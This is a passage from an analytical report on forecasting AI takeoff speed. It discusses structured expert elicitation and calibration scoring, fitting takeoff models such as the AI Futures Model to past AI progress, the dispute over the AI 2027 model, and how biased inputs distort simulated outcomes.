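The direct answers now look far too low. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on several benchmarks. This gives limited support to asking for inputs instead, because participants supplied only some of the inputs and Epoch AI had designed the model. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of splitting up the question from the benefit of using Epoch AI's theory of how the parts fit together.

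Psychologists have studied simpler cases, in which people estimate an unfamiliar quantity either directly or by multiplying estimates of its parts. In experiments published in 1994, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong found that splitting a quantity into parts improved estimates of extreme and very uncertain quantities but often made estimates of other quantities worse. Takeoff speed belongs to the first group, which is an argument for asking experts about its parts.

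The benefit depends on how well people know the parts. If four parts are each typically wrong by a factor of 2, and their errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of 4, which is better than a direct guess that is typically wrong by a factor of 10. If each part is typically wrong by a factor of 3, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 9, which is only slightly better than the direct guess. Shared errors make the product less accurate because they no longer partly cancel.

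A takeoff simulation is also more sensitive to errors than a simple multiplication. In the first example of the law of motion, raising β from 0.5 to 0.75 turned acceleration into slowdown. An error of that size would not be surprising in almost any expert's answer, and in a multiplication it would change the result by 50%.

Experts often do not know a model's parameters well. The Direct Approach model requires an estimate of how quickly trained judges can tell real text from text written by AI, and Epoch AI took its distribution from an internal poll. The 15th percentile was 9.84 and the 85th was 290, a thirtyfold range that still leaves out 30 percent of the probability. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* calls this perhaps the most subjective parameter, because reliable data do not yet exist. Experts in machine learning have no special knowledge of such a quantity, and averaging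 more of their estimates would not supply any.

This objection is strong against questions about unlimited labour, but weaker against questions about doubling a team or losing half its chips, because managers face similar questions when they plan budgets. It also applies to direct forecasts. Someone who cannot say how a hundred times the labour would affect research has no obvious basis for saying how long takeoff will last, unless they rely on other evidence, such as the record of past technologies.

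People who choose a model's parameters don't always accept the resulting forecast. With Eli Lifland's parameters, the December 2025 AI Futures Model gave a 43 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of fully automated coding. His overall estimate was higher, at 60 percent, mainly because the model left out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy, and because companies could shift to research that needs less compute. Such adjustments are useful when the forecaster explains them, as Lifland did, because a later version of the model could include the missing factors. A survey could collect the same information by asking each expert for both the parameters and the outcome, showing them what their parameters imply, and letting them revise either one.

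## Structured elicitation and tests of expert calibration

An expert may give a range that is much too narrow, even if the modeller words the question carefully. Suppose an expert's 90 percent range for r is 1.1 to 2.2, and the modeller fits a lognormal distribution to it. Only 2 percent of draws from that distribution are below 1. But if this expert's 90 percent ranges contain the truth only 40 percent of the time, the distribution should be about three times as wide on a logarithmic scale, which puts 25 percent of draws below 1.

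Experts are often overconfident. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered questions from their own fields whose true answers were already known or later became known. About three quarters of the experts failed a statistical test of calibration at the 5 percent level.

Structured elicitation collects expert judgements using a protocol that sets who answers, in what order, and how an analyst combines the answers. Informal surveys by modellers often leave some of these choices unspecified.

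### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

The research organisation RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a process in which experts read the same briefing and each write down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, including the arguments behind outlying answers. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. The analyst usually takes the mean or median of the last round's estimates. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

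In the IDEA format (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts answer alone, discuss their answers as a group, and then answer alone again. The analyst combines the second set of answers. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses this format because it reduces overconfidence. Because experts state their confidence, the analyst can also tell when one person's limits are 60 percent limits and another's are 95 percent limits.

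In the Sheffield framework, SHELF, experts agree on one distribution instead of averaging their answers. A small group meets with a facilitator, and each expert privately writes down plausible limits, a median and quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's answers and shows all the curves to the group. After discussing their differences, the experts choose the distribution that a rational and impartial observer of the discussion might hold. This works well when experts disagree because they know different things. It is riskier for a parameter like σ. One camp thinks experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs and the other does not, so the group could compromise on a distribution that neither camp believes.

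### Cooke's classical model

Unlike these three protocols, the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model checks how good each expert's probabilities are. Experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the quantities the study needs and for test questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews 33 studies, in which panels of 4 to 21 experts answered between 7 and 17 test questions.

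Suppose that an expert's 90 percent ranges contain 4 of 10 true values. If each range really had a 90 percent chance of containing the truth, the probability of 4 or fewer successes would be:

Σ (k = 0 to 4) C(10,k) · 0.9^k · 0.1^(10−k) ≈ 0.00015

Cooke's calibration score uses the same idea but also takes account of where the true values fall. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, calls these expected shares p_i and the observed shares s_i. With N test questions, the deviation between them is:

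D = 2N · Σ s_i · ln(s_i/p_i)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a deviation at least this large. Analysts read it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten questions, three experts might score as follows:

| True values below the 5th percentile, from 5th to 50th, from 50th to 95th, and above | Inside the 90% range | Calibration score |
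|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 4, 1 | 9 of 10 | 0.68 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 of 10 | 0.0018 |
| 0, 2, 2, 6 | 4 of 10 | 0.00003 |

The last two experts have equally poor ranges, but one of them is also consistently too low and scores about fifty times worse. (The scores differ from 0.00015 because they count more kinds of error and because the chi-square distribution is only a rough approximation for ten questions.)

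An expert could do well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke adds an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the span of all the experts' answers and the true value, plus a margin. If g_i is the share of this span that lies in interval i, the expert's information on that question is:

Σ p_i · ln(p_i/g_i)

On a span from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 20, 40 and 60 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles gets an information score of 0.56. Halving the width of the range, to 30, 40 and 50, raises the score to 1.15.

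An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the average information score, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the test questions. Overconfidence lowers an expert's weight under this rule. An expert with a calibration score of 0.68 and an information score of 0.56 gets about 180 times the weight of one whose respective scores are 0.0018 and 1.15. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best combination gave one expert all the weight.

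The last step is to average the experts' probability distributions using these weights. Averaging their percentiles instead is easier but can be badly misleading. Suppose one expert's 90 percent range for r is 0.5 to 0.7 and another's is 1.5 to 1.9. Averaging the percentiles with equal weights gives a range of 1.0 to 1.3, which implies that r is almost certainly above 1, even though one of the two experts is nearly sure that it is below 1. Averaging the distributions gives a probability of about one half that r is above 1. Colson and Cooke report that averaged percentiles failed the calibration test at the 5 percent level in 18 of the 33 studies.

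### Whether the weights help

Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when Colson and Cooke scored both on the questions used to set the performance weights. This is weak evidence because the weights were set using the answers to those same questions. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested the method on other questions by leaving out one test question at a time, setting the weights using the rest, and scoring the prediction for the missing one. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

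Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights, because the expert who did worst on the missing question gains weight just before the analyst scores that question. Cooke later illustrated this with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80 percent, another at 20 percent, and ten tosses come up heads five times. The experts deserve equal weight, so the combined forecast is 50 percent. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the expert who favoured heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the forecast probability of that tail drops to 32 percent. Leaving out a head lowers its forecast probability by the same amount.

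Cooke instead split the questions in each of 13 studies in half and used each half to set the experts' weights for the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of 26 comparisons. Cooke put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but the binomial probability is about 0.005. The evidence is weaker still because the comparisons came in pairs that shared the same experts.

Later tests used more data. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng repeated the leave-one-out test on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but they found no significant advantage when they extended the test to 40 studies. Colson and Cooke set weights on 80 percent of the questions and tested them on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, with a combined score 1.44 times as high on average. When Cooke and colleagues extended this to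 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42.

Performance weights did better in these comparisons because they gave narrower ranges. On held-out questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5, so the loss in calibration is small, but a takeoff modeller who is mainly worried about missing an extreme outcome might still prefer equal weights.

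Most of the improvement in single best estimates came from combining the experts' whole distributions instead of averaging their medians, and combining distributions requires no test questions. Averaging the medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as those from performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times as large as those from equally weighted distributions. Weighting the distributions by performance instead of equally therefore reduced the error by only about 12 percent.

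Cooke devised the method and co-wrote both large reviews, which evaluate it by the score it was designed to raise. An analysis by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues is somewhat reassuring because it also compared how close the performance-weighted and equally weighted medians were to the truth. On held-out questions from older studies, the performance-weighted median was closer 74 percent of the time.

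The best evidence that experts differ in skill comes from shuffling their answers. Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned answers among the experts in each panel 1,000 times, which breaks up any consistently good or bad record. The real panel's average calibration score exceeded 95 percent of the shuffled ones in 20 of the 49 studies, when only two or three would be expected if the differences between experts were luck.

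### Energy costs, where forecasts met outcomes

All of these tests use questions chosen because analysts could check the answers. The quantities a study is meant to estimate usually remain unobserved, but energy technology is an exception. Energy models take future costs as inputs, much as takeoff simulations take r, and some of those costs are now known.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Jing Meng and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts of 2019 costs for six technologies against the actual costs. The forecasts came from expert elicitations and from four statistical methods that extrapolated past costs over time or as production grew. The statistical methods' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were much more likely to contain the actual cost than the experts' ranges, and their medians were closer for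 five of the six technologies. Both approaches underestimated progress in almost every case, probably because government policy and markets changed the whole energy sector.

The six technologies benefited from the same changes, so they are not six independent tests. The comparison is still a reason to rely on measured trends for the growth of algorithmic efficiency, but it offers no alternative to experts for estimating σ when labour is a thousand times as plentiful, because there is no record of that case to extrapolate from. It also shows that weighting experts by performance corrects only part of the error if nearly all of them expect too little progress.

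### Structured elicitation in AI risk modelling

Recent AI work with these protocols has focused on misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, with parameters for the number of attackers and attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of these models in two rounds, with a discussion in between.

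The experts disagreed far more about open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Both findings are discouraging for takeoff modellers, whose parameters are mostly open-ended quantities and describe AI much more capable than today's.

The form of the questions is more promising. Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate a parameter assuming that a particular benchmark task was the hardest an AI could reliably do, then repeated the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. A takeoff modeller could similarly ask how much sooner a team would reach a fixed result if AI could reliably do research tasks that take a person a day, a week or a month. The answers would show how uplift grows with capability, which a simulation needs to know and can't get from a single estimate.

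Structured elicitation can take up to a month of experts' part-time work for one risk model, so several groups have tried using language models as respondents. Lorenz and Fritz ran Delphi panels of five copies of one model, each with a different professional persona, such as a malware analyst. To check the panels' accuracy, they hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, were off by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other agents' scores was off by 12 to 20 points.

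The simulated panelists' plausible ranges were less useful. They contained the true score in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated intervals. Agreement within a panel is also poor evidence of certainty. On a set of ransomware questions, sharing feedback cut the average difference between personas run on the same model from 2.4 to 0.5 percentage points, but the difference between the two models fell only from 4.8 to 4.4. A modeller who uses simulated experts should compare several models and keep each model's first-round answers.

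Simulated panels also diverged most from human ones on distant extrapolations. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts. For 2300, the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. Nobody yet knows which estimates are right, but estimating takeoff parameters requires this kind of extrapolation.

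Simulated panels may be most useful for testing questions before human experts see them. In the ransomware study, the simulated experts gave surprisingly low estimates of the ransom paid. Their written reasoning showed that most had started from the average over all attacks, including those where the victim paid nothing. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, most of the gap disappeared. The same check might have caught the ambiguity in Anthropic's question about productivity uplift.

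*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed who should answer such questions. People who understand both AI and the relevant field are scarce, and good general forecasters may lack the technical knowledge. Language models are plentiful, but using them to assess AI risk is circular, because the estimates come from the kind of system under assessment. The circularity is at least as bad for takeoff, where a model would be estimating how useful its own successors will be. Jackson and colleagues also note that nobody can validate a model of a catastrophe that has not happened by comparing it with real cases. They suggest checking separate parts of a model with randomized trials, which would work better for estimating researcher uplift than for estimating σ.

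### Test questions for AI research

A good test question resembles the parameter and has an answer that the experts cannot look up. Cooke and colleagues advise looking for experiments that someone has done but not published. AI companies have many of these, so the secrecy that hampers modellers elsewhere could help here, if companies released the answers after the elicitation. Possible questions include:

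- for λ, how much sooner 128 agents reached a fixed result than 8 agents did
- for σ, how much a team's progress slowed when it lost half its computing power
- for returns to research, how much less computing power a new training method needed to match an older model
- for researcher uplift, the result of a finished but unpublished randomized trial

A company's staff might already know its results, so an analyst would have to test them on another company's. Alternatively, the analyst could ask them to forecast results that aren't out yet, since many AI results arrive within months.

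Ten questions are enough to expose gross overconfidence but not milder cases. With ten questions, a simple test at the 5 percent significance level requires at least seven of an expert's 90 percent ranges to contain the truth. An expert whose ranges contain the truth only 70 percent of the time would fail this test about a third of the time.

It is harder to know whether skill on test questions carries over to conditions that have never occurred. Ecologists had a similar problem when they asked what would happen if Asian carp established themselves in Lake Erie. Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues (2014), in *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, found that performance weights gave better-calibrated and more informative answers than equal weights on test questions from the experts' field. This does not show that the weights improved the forecasts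 for the lake. The shuffling result has the same limitation, since it shows only that skill persists from one checkable question to another.

Some of that skill probably transfers. Someone who has learned to state wide enough ranges may also do so on unfamiliar questions, but detailed knowledge of today's research teams might not help much in judging a team a thousand times as large.

AI researchers could test this more directly than ecologists can. An analyst could show experts how groups of up to 8 AI agents performed on an unpublished research task, then ask them to predict ranges for the performance of 16 agents and of 1,000. If the experts who predicted best for 16 agents also predicted best for 1,000, a modeller would have some reason to use performance weights for takeoff parameters. If the experts' ranking changed completely, equal weights would be safer. If almost everyone's ranges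 missed the result for 1,000 agents, the modeller should widen the combined range, regardless of the weights used.

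## Fitting parameters to the history of AI progress

A modeller can also fit parameters to the record of AI progress, choosing the values that make a simulation reproduce it.

Modellers first choose a data series and set the simulation's inputs from the historical record. Suppose research effort tripled every year for three years, and efficiency rose from 1 to 3, then 9, then 27. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and the correct initial growth rate, the law of motion gives efficiencies of 3.2, 10.8 and 38.3. Modellers usually measure the mismatch by summing the squared differences between the logarithms of the simulated and recorded values, so that an estimate that is double the recorded value counts the same in any year. Raising β reduces the mismatch, which reaches zero at β = 0.6. Modellers then run the equation forward with the fitted values.

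### How the AI Futures Model sets its constants

The AI Futures Model solves for its constants a few at a time. It starts with estimates of how the leading company's staff and computing power have grown. An estimate of how fast software efficiency grew in 2024 sets the scale of the law of motion. The simulation then gives effective compute at each past date.

The developers next use the release dates of the AI models METR measured to convert the trend in time horizons by date into a trend by effective compute. For example, if effective compute grew tenfold a year while horizons doubled every four months, each doubling required about 2.2 times as much effective compute. The developers extrapolate this trend to the horizon they think AI would need to replace all of a company's coders, which gives the effective compute for fully automated coding. That value and an estimate of today's coding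 uplift determine the curve for the share of coding tasks AI can do at lower levels of effective compute.

Forecasters set the required horizon by judgement. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland's estimate was about 130 years. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would take 28 months to grow from one year to 130.

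The developers also have to judge whether doublings get easier. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend must eventually bend upwards. In their model, each doubling takes a fixed fraction, d, of the growth in effective compute that the previous one took. If effective compute grows steadily and the next doubling takes a time T, the horizon becomes infinite after T/(1−d):

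| d | Years to an infinite horizon if T is 4 months | If T is 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.92 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 0.95 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| 1 | never | never |

The past constrains d only loosely. Lifland's intuitions about coding projects implied a d of about 0.93 when he compared tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks, and about 0.7 when he compared weeks with years. He settled on a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fit past horizons poorly. In METR's note on its smaller model, Kwa points out that changing d could move fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

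T depends more on data. In April 2026, new measurements led Kokotajlo to lower T from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to lower it to 4.5. If d is 0.92, lowering T from 5.5 months to 4 makes the horizon become infinite about 19 months sooner. Their median forecasts moved by roughly a year and a half, although they had changed other inputs too.

By August, the developers preferred to fit the model to coding uplift. Their simplified version assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of a coder's output that AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 when AI can replace the coders. The added part must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

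The doubling time is hard to fit. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Anthropic's staff surveys showed coding uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about 2 months. Correcting for an unusually capable model at the end of the period raises this to 3.5 months. The developers reason that employees who exaggerate by a constant factor would not distort the trend, but the surveys had different questions and respondents each time, so a constant factor is unlikely. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues. Using 3.5 months instead shortens the 21 months to 15.

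The August revision also corrected an error in the fit. Earlier versions had estimated recent growth in effective compute as if people were still doing all the research. AI was already contributing, so effective compute had grown faster than estimated, and each gain in time horizon had required more of it than the fit implied. The forecasts included AI's contribution but the fit did not, so the forecasts were too early.

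Some parts of the model fit perfectly because they have as many constants as there are numbers to fit. For example, the model uses a straight line to convert effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The line's level and slope are set to match the index's value in August, 161, and its growth rate, 15 points a year. A straight line can always match one value and one growth rate, so the fit is no evidence that the relation is linear.

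### METR's smaller model

Kwa's eight-parameter model needs less fitting. In this report's notation, with K for computing power, L for human labour and f for the share of research tasks that AI can do, its law of motion is:

dA/dt = δ · [L/(1−f)]^a · K^b · A^(1−β)

People work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so their labour on each of those tasks rises as the automated fraction of tasks, f, grows. The odds of automation, f/(1−f), grow in proportion to effective compute, K·A, raised to the power v.

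Kwa fixed the state of the model in January 2026 and drew the rest of the parameters from ranges, rather than fitting them to a long series. Efficiency was growing fivefold a year, computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year, and f was between a quarter and a half. The range for 1/v, which measures how slowly automation responds to better AI, was 1.5 to 4.2.

That range alone spreads the forecast over more than five years. Going from f = 1/3 to f = 0.99 multiplies the odds of automation by 198, so effective compute must rise by a factor of 198^(1/v). At a constant growth rate of 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), this takes 3.1 years if 1/v is 1.5 and 8.7 years if it is 4.2. The full model lets growth rates change and puts the median in 2032. Kwa suggests estimating v by repeating uplift studies over time, or by giving older AI models the tasks that people now give to newer ones.

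The ranges are also independent of one another, so they allow combinations that the past makes unlikely. Take the middle of Kwa's ranges for a and b, and suppose that staff had been doubling every year before 2026 and computing power growing 2.6-fold, the rates he assumes for the next few years. Leaving aside AI's small contribution, steady fivefold growth in efficiency then requires:

β = (a·ln 2 + b·ln 2.6)/ln 5 ≈ 0.5

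Kwa draws β from 0.3 to 1. With β = 1 and the same inputs, running the equation backwards from January 2026 brings efficiency to zero about ten months earlier, which is absurd. This result depends on the inputs. If computing power had been growing fourfold a year, the steady value of β would be about 0.7, and efficiency may not have been growing fivefold for long. Still, a modeller who believed past growth was steady could discard many of the high-β draws, which would make the forecast earlier.

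### Why a good fit can leave parameters open

In the example of tripling effort, λ = β = 0.6 matched the record exactly. Any other equal pair, such as λ = β = 1 or λ = β = 0.5, would match it just as well, because steady growth determines only the ratio of λ to β.

The difference appears when effort stops growing steadily. If research effort jumps 100-fold, the pace of progress rises 100-fold with λ = β = 1 and tenfold with λ = β = 0.5. Before the jump, a tenfold gain in efficiency took 2.1 years in both cases. Afterwards it takes one month in the first case and nearly five months in the second. The modeller could not have determined which to expect from data on the steady period, however plentiful or precise.

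Real data are also imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tasks had become too easy to distinguish between the best models. The interval covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress if each doubling takes four months. A modeller who wants to know whether the trend is speeding up or slowing down has to rely on these latest points, which are the noisiest.

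The inputs also grew together, which makes their effects hard to separate, as with estimates of r. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while computing power grew exponentially. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that the growth in computing power plausibly drove the trend. In its model, if OpenAI's computing power follows the company's projections, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability seven years later than in a simple extrapolation. A model that attributes the same past progress to research staff could also fit the record, but would forecast a much smaller delay.

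A fit that assumes steady growth also depends on which years the modeller treats as steady. Horizons have doubled faster since 2024, roughly every four months. Kokotajlo thought in December 2025 that this was probably temporary, because companies had begun spending far more on reinforcement learning and could not keep raising its share of their training budgets. With purely exponential growth in horizons and his other parameters unchanged, the AI Futures Project's model reached fully automated coding in 2034. Using the four-month doubling time moved that date to 2030.

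### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The best-known criticism of a fitted AI forecast is of the model behind *AI 2027*. A computational physicist who writes as titotal published the criticism in June 2025 after going through the model's code. The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's time horizons to the level of a superhuman coder, and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the last.

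With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that curve becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and many of the simulations still produced a superhuman coder within a couple of years. The forecast depended heavily on the 10 percent, but the original model included no uncertainty in that number.

titotal also ran the model backwards. The faster-than-exponential curve missed METR's past measurements by a wide margin. The model implied that AI had made research about two thirds faster since 2022, though one of its own forecasters put the gain at 3 to 30 percent.

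The description of the second method included an S-shaped curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. The curve could not have helped much anyway, because data from the rising part of an S-curve provide very little information about where it will flatten. The forecasters had therefore assumed a ceiling. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling instead, the fit showed AI already close to the highest score it would ever reach.

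titotal then fitted two curves of his own to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past about equally well. By 2030, one predicted an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. METR had only 11 data points, and the *AI 2027* model had more parameters than either curve.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, accepts several of these points. The model's poor match with the past came largely from a bug in how the code estimated AI's contribution to research. Fixing it delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the project's own. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to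 30 percent.

The project defended the bending curve and said it should have given the curve more weight. On the starting horizon, it replied that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable AI already is, so someone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which shifts the whole curve later. The project gave little weight to the fit with early models because METR had measured them on different kinds of tasks. It argued that the alternative to an imperfect model was intuition alone.

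The reply about the starting horizon is convincing. It also concedes titotal's main point, since the case for the bending curve rests on an argument about what very capable AI must be like and hardly on the data. Choosing a curve this way is legitimate, but a good match with METR's measurements then adds little support. The bending curve matched the past much better after the bug fix, which the project called luck because it had not checked before publication.

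### Getting more from the same history

A modeller can keep every set of parameters that reproduces the record within its margin of error and run all of them forward, instead of reporting one best fit. In the tripling example, the surviving sets would run from λ = β = 0.2 or lower up to λ = β = 1, and their forecasts for a 100-fold jump in effort would range from 2.5 times the old pace to 100 times. This range shows how little the record narrows the forecast. Running whole sets also preserves the relationships between parameters, which would be lost if each parameter were drawn independently.

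Filtering the runs can change the forecast speed of takeoff as well as its date. In 17 percent of runs of the December 2025 AI Futures Model, improvements in research taste alone made each doubling of research speed take less than 0.7 times as long as the last. Among runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, the share was about 35 percent. In this model, early automation of coding would therefore be evidence for a fast takeoff, partly because the developers assumed that coding ability and research taste improve together.

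Bayesian priors express what the modeller believed before seeing the data. They can rule out implausible values that fit the data, but they can't make up for information the data lack. If λ and r are independent in the prior, a long record of steady growth narrows the distribution for r and leaves the one for λ unchanged. For the same reason, the average λ of 1.40 that Ho and Whitfill obtained from average growth rates probably depends a good deal on their prior. Comparing the distributions before and after fitting shows which parameters the data informed.

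Withholding recent data tests whether a fit predicts anything. A forecast published in advance, such as the many dated predictions in *AI 2027*, does this automatically. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised their estimate to about 75 percent. That is a respectable result for such an aggressive forecast. A test like this will eventually distinguish titotal's two curves, which diverge within a few years. If growth stayed steady, it would not distinguish λ = β = 1 from λ = β = 0.5, because both predict the same growth.

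Separating those requires an episode in which an input departed from its trend. A company might double its staff while its new chips are late, or gain computing power while its staff stays the same. The departure has to be large. Suppose research effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year, and effort suddenly doubles, then resumes its old growth rate. Over the next year, efficiency rises 5.0-fold with λ = β = 1 and 4.1-fold with λ = β = 0.5. Published estimates of efficiency growth are far too imprecise to distinguish these two results. A modeller would need many such episodes, much better measurements, or a much larger jump.

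### What the 2026 acceleration adds

A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether data from 2026 would narrow its forecasts. The project replied that they should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily grow. If automation looked further away, the forecast would spread over more years, because in the model, computing power and staff grow more slowly in later years.

METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. This is the most useful event so far for fitting parameters, because the earlier record contains so little feedback. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speedup from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months before that calculation, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that AI would replace a company's whole research staff before 2029.

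As of July, capabilities had been advancing at about 75 percent of the pace in the same scenario. If both comparisons hold, the feedback is stronger than in the scenario, meaning that AI speeds up research more at a given level of capability. This conclusion requires both series, and it is tentative because the comparisons are a few months apart and one depends on a judgement about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

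The acceleration alone is not enough to estimate each exponent separately. A doubled pace could come from a large rise in effective labour with a low λ, or from a smaller rise with a high λ, and nobody has measured researcher uplift well enough to tell which. Research computing power was growing at the same time, so its effect is still hard to separate from that of labour.

β would show up if AI's contribution stopped rising for a while. Suppose efficiency had been tripling every year before AI doubled the pace, and that the other inputs kept growing as before. A year later, the pace would have fallen back to 1.2 times its old level with β = 1, but only to 1.4 times with β = 0.5. AI companies are unlikely to provide this test on purpose, because it would mean a year without better AI researchers. A deliberate slowdown might provide it, if companies kept records of staff, computing power and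 efficiency throughout.

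## How a biased input changes a simulated outcome

A bias in an input can cause a larger or smaller error in a simulation's result, depending on where the input enters the equations, the values of the other inputs, and how far ahead the simulation runs.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. The law of motion becomes:

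dA/dt = k · A^(1+φ), where φ = λ − β

Efficiency starts at 1, and k is its initial growth rate. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general rule for how long such an equation takes to reach a given level. Each small gain takes a time equal to the gain divided by the speed of progress at that level, and adding up these times gives the total. For a gain by a factor of M, the total is:

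t = (1 − M^(−φ)) / (k·φ), or ln(M)/k when φ = 0

This example uses λ = 0.5 and a thousandfold gain in efficiency. Efficiency tripled every year before automation, and automation immediately makes progress five times as fast, so k is 5 × ln 3, or about 5.49. At the old pace, the gain would have taken 6.3 years.

| r | φ | Years to a thousandfold gain | Final pace, relative to the historical pace |
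|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.125 | 2.0 | 2.1 times |
| 1 | 0 | 1.26 | 5 times |
| 1.2 | 0.083 | 0.96 | 8.9 times |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 28 times |

### Overstating the initial speedup

The formula uses k only as a divisor, so an error in k changes all the times by the same proportion. If automation makes progress three times as fast rather than five, all the times in the table are 40 percent too short. Doubling the initial speed in Forethought's simulation likewise makes the whole intelligence explosion happen twice as fast and doubles its maximum pace.

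Errors of this size are easy to make. Forethought compared several estimates of how much full automation would speed up software progress. Five researchers' direct estimates of the total effect implied a factor of 10, but their separate estimates of the sources of the speedup implied 28. A survey about working with less computing power gave 21, and a simple production function gave 15. Forethought chose a lower median of 8 to be conservative. In the worked case with r = 1.2, replacing 10 with 28 cuts the time for a thousandfold gain from nearly six months to two months.

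A Monte Carlo simulation does not reveal this kind of bias. If the whole range for the initial speedup is twice as high as it should be, every run finishes in half the correct time. The slowest run still takes the same multiple of the fastest run's time, so nothing in the spread of results looks wrong.

An error in an input sometimes shrinks before it reaches k. Suppose a modeller calculates the speedup from researchers' self-reported uplift, which may be too high because people count work they would not have done without AI. If reported uplift is twice the true value and the elasticity is 0.55, the calculated pace is 1.46 times the true pace, and simulated times are 32 percent too short. With an elasticity of 0.3, they are only 19 percent too short.

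The same exaggeration has a different effect in the simplified model from the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, where the part of a coder's output that AI adds doubles every five months. If AI adds only half as much today as the modeller thinks, the forecast is one doubling, or five months, too early, whether full automation is two years away or ten.

### A small error in r

A modeller could easily put r on the wrong side of 1. If research effort triples every year, raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 only raises annual efficiency growth from 2.4-fold to 3.7-fold.

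How much this matters depends on the size of the gain. The next table keeps the initial pace at five times the historical one.

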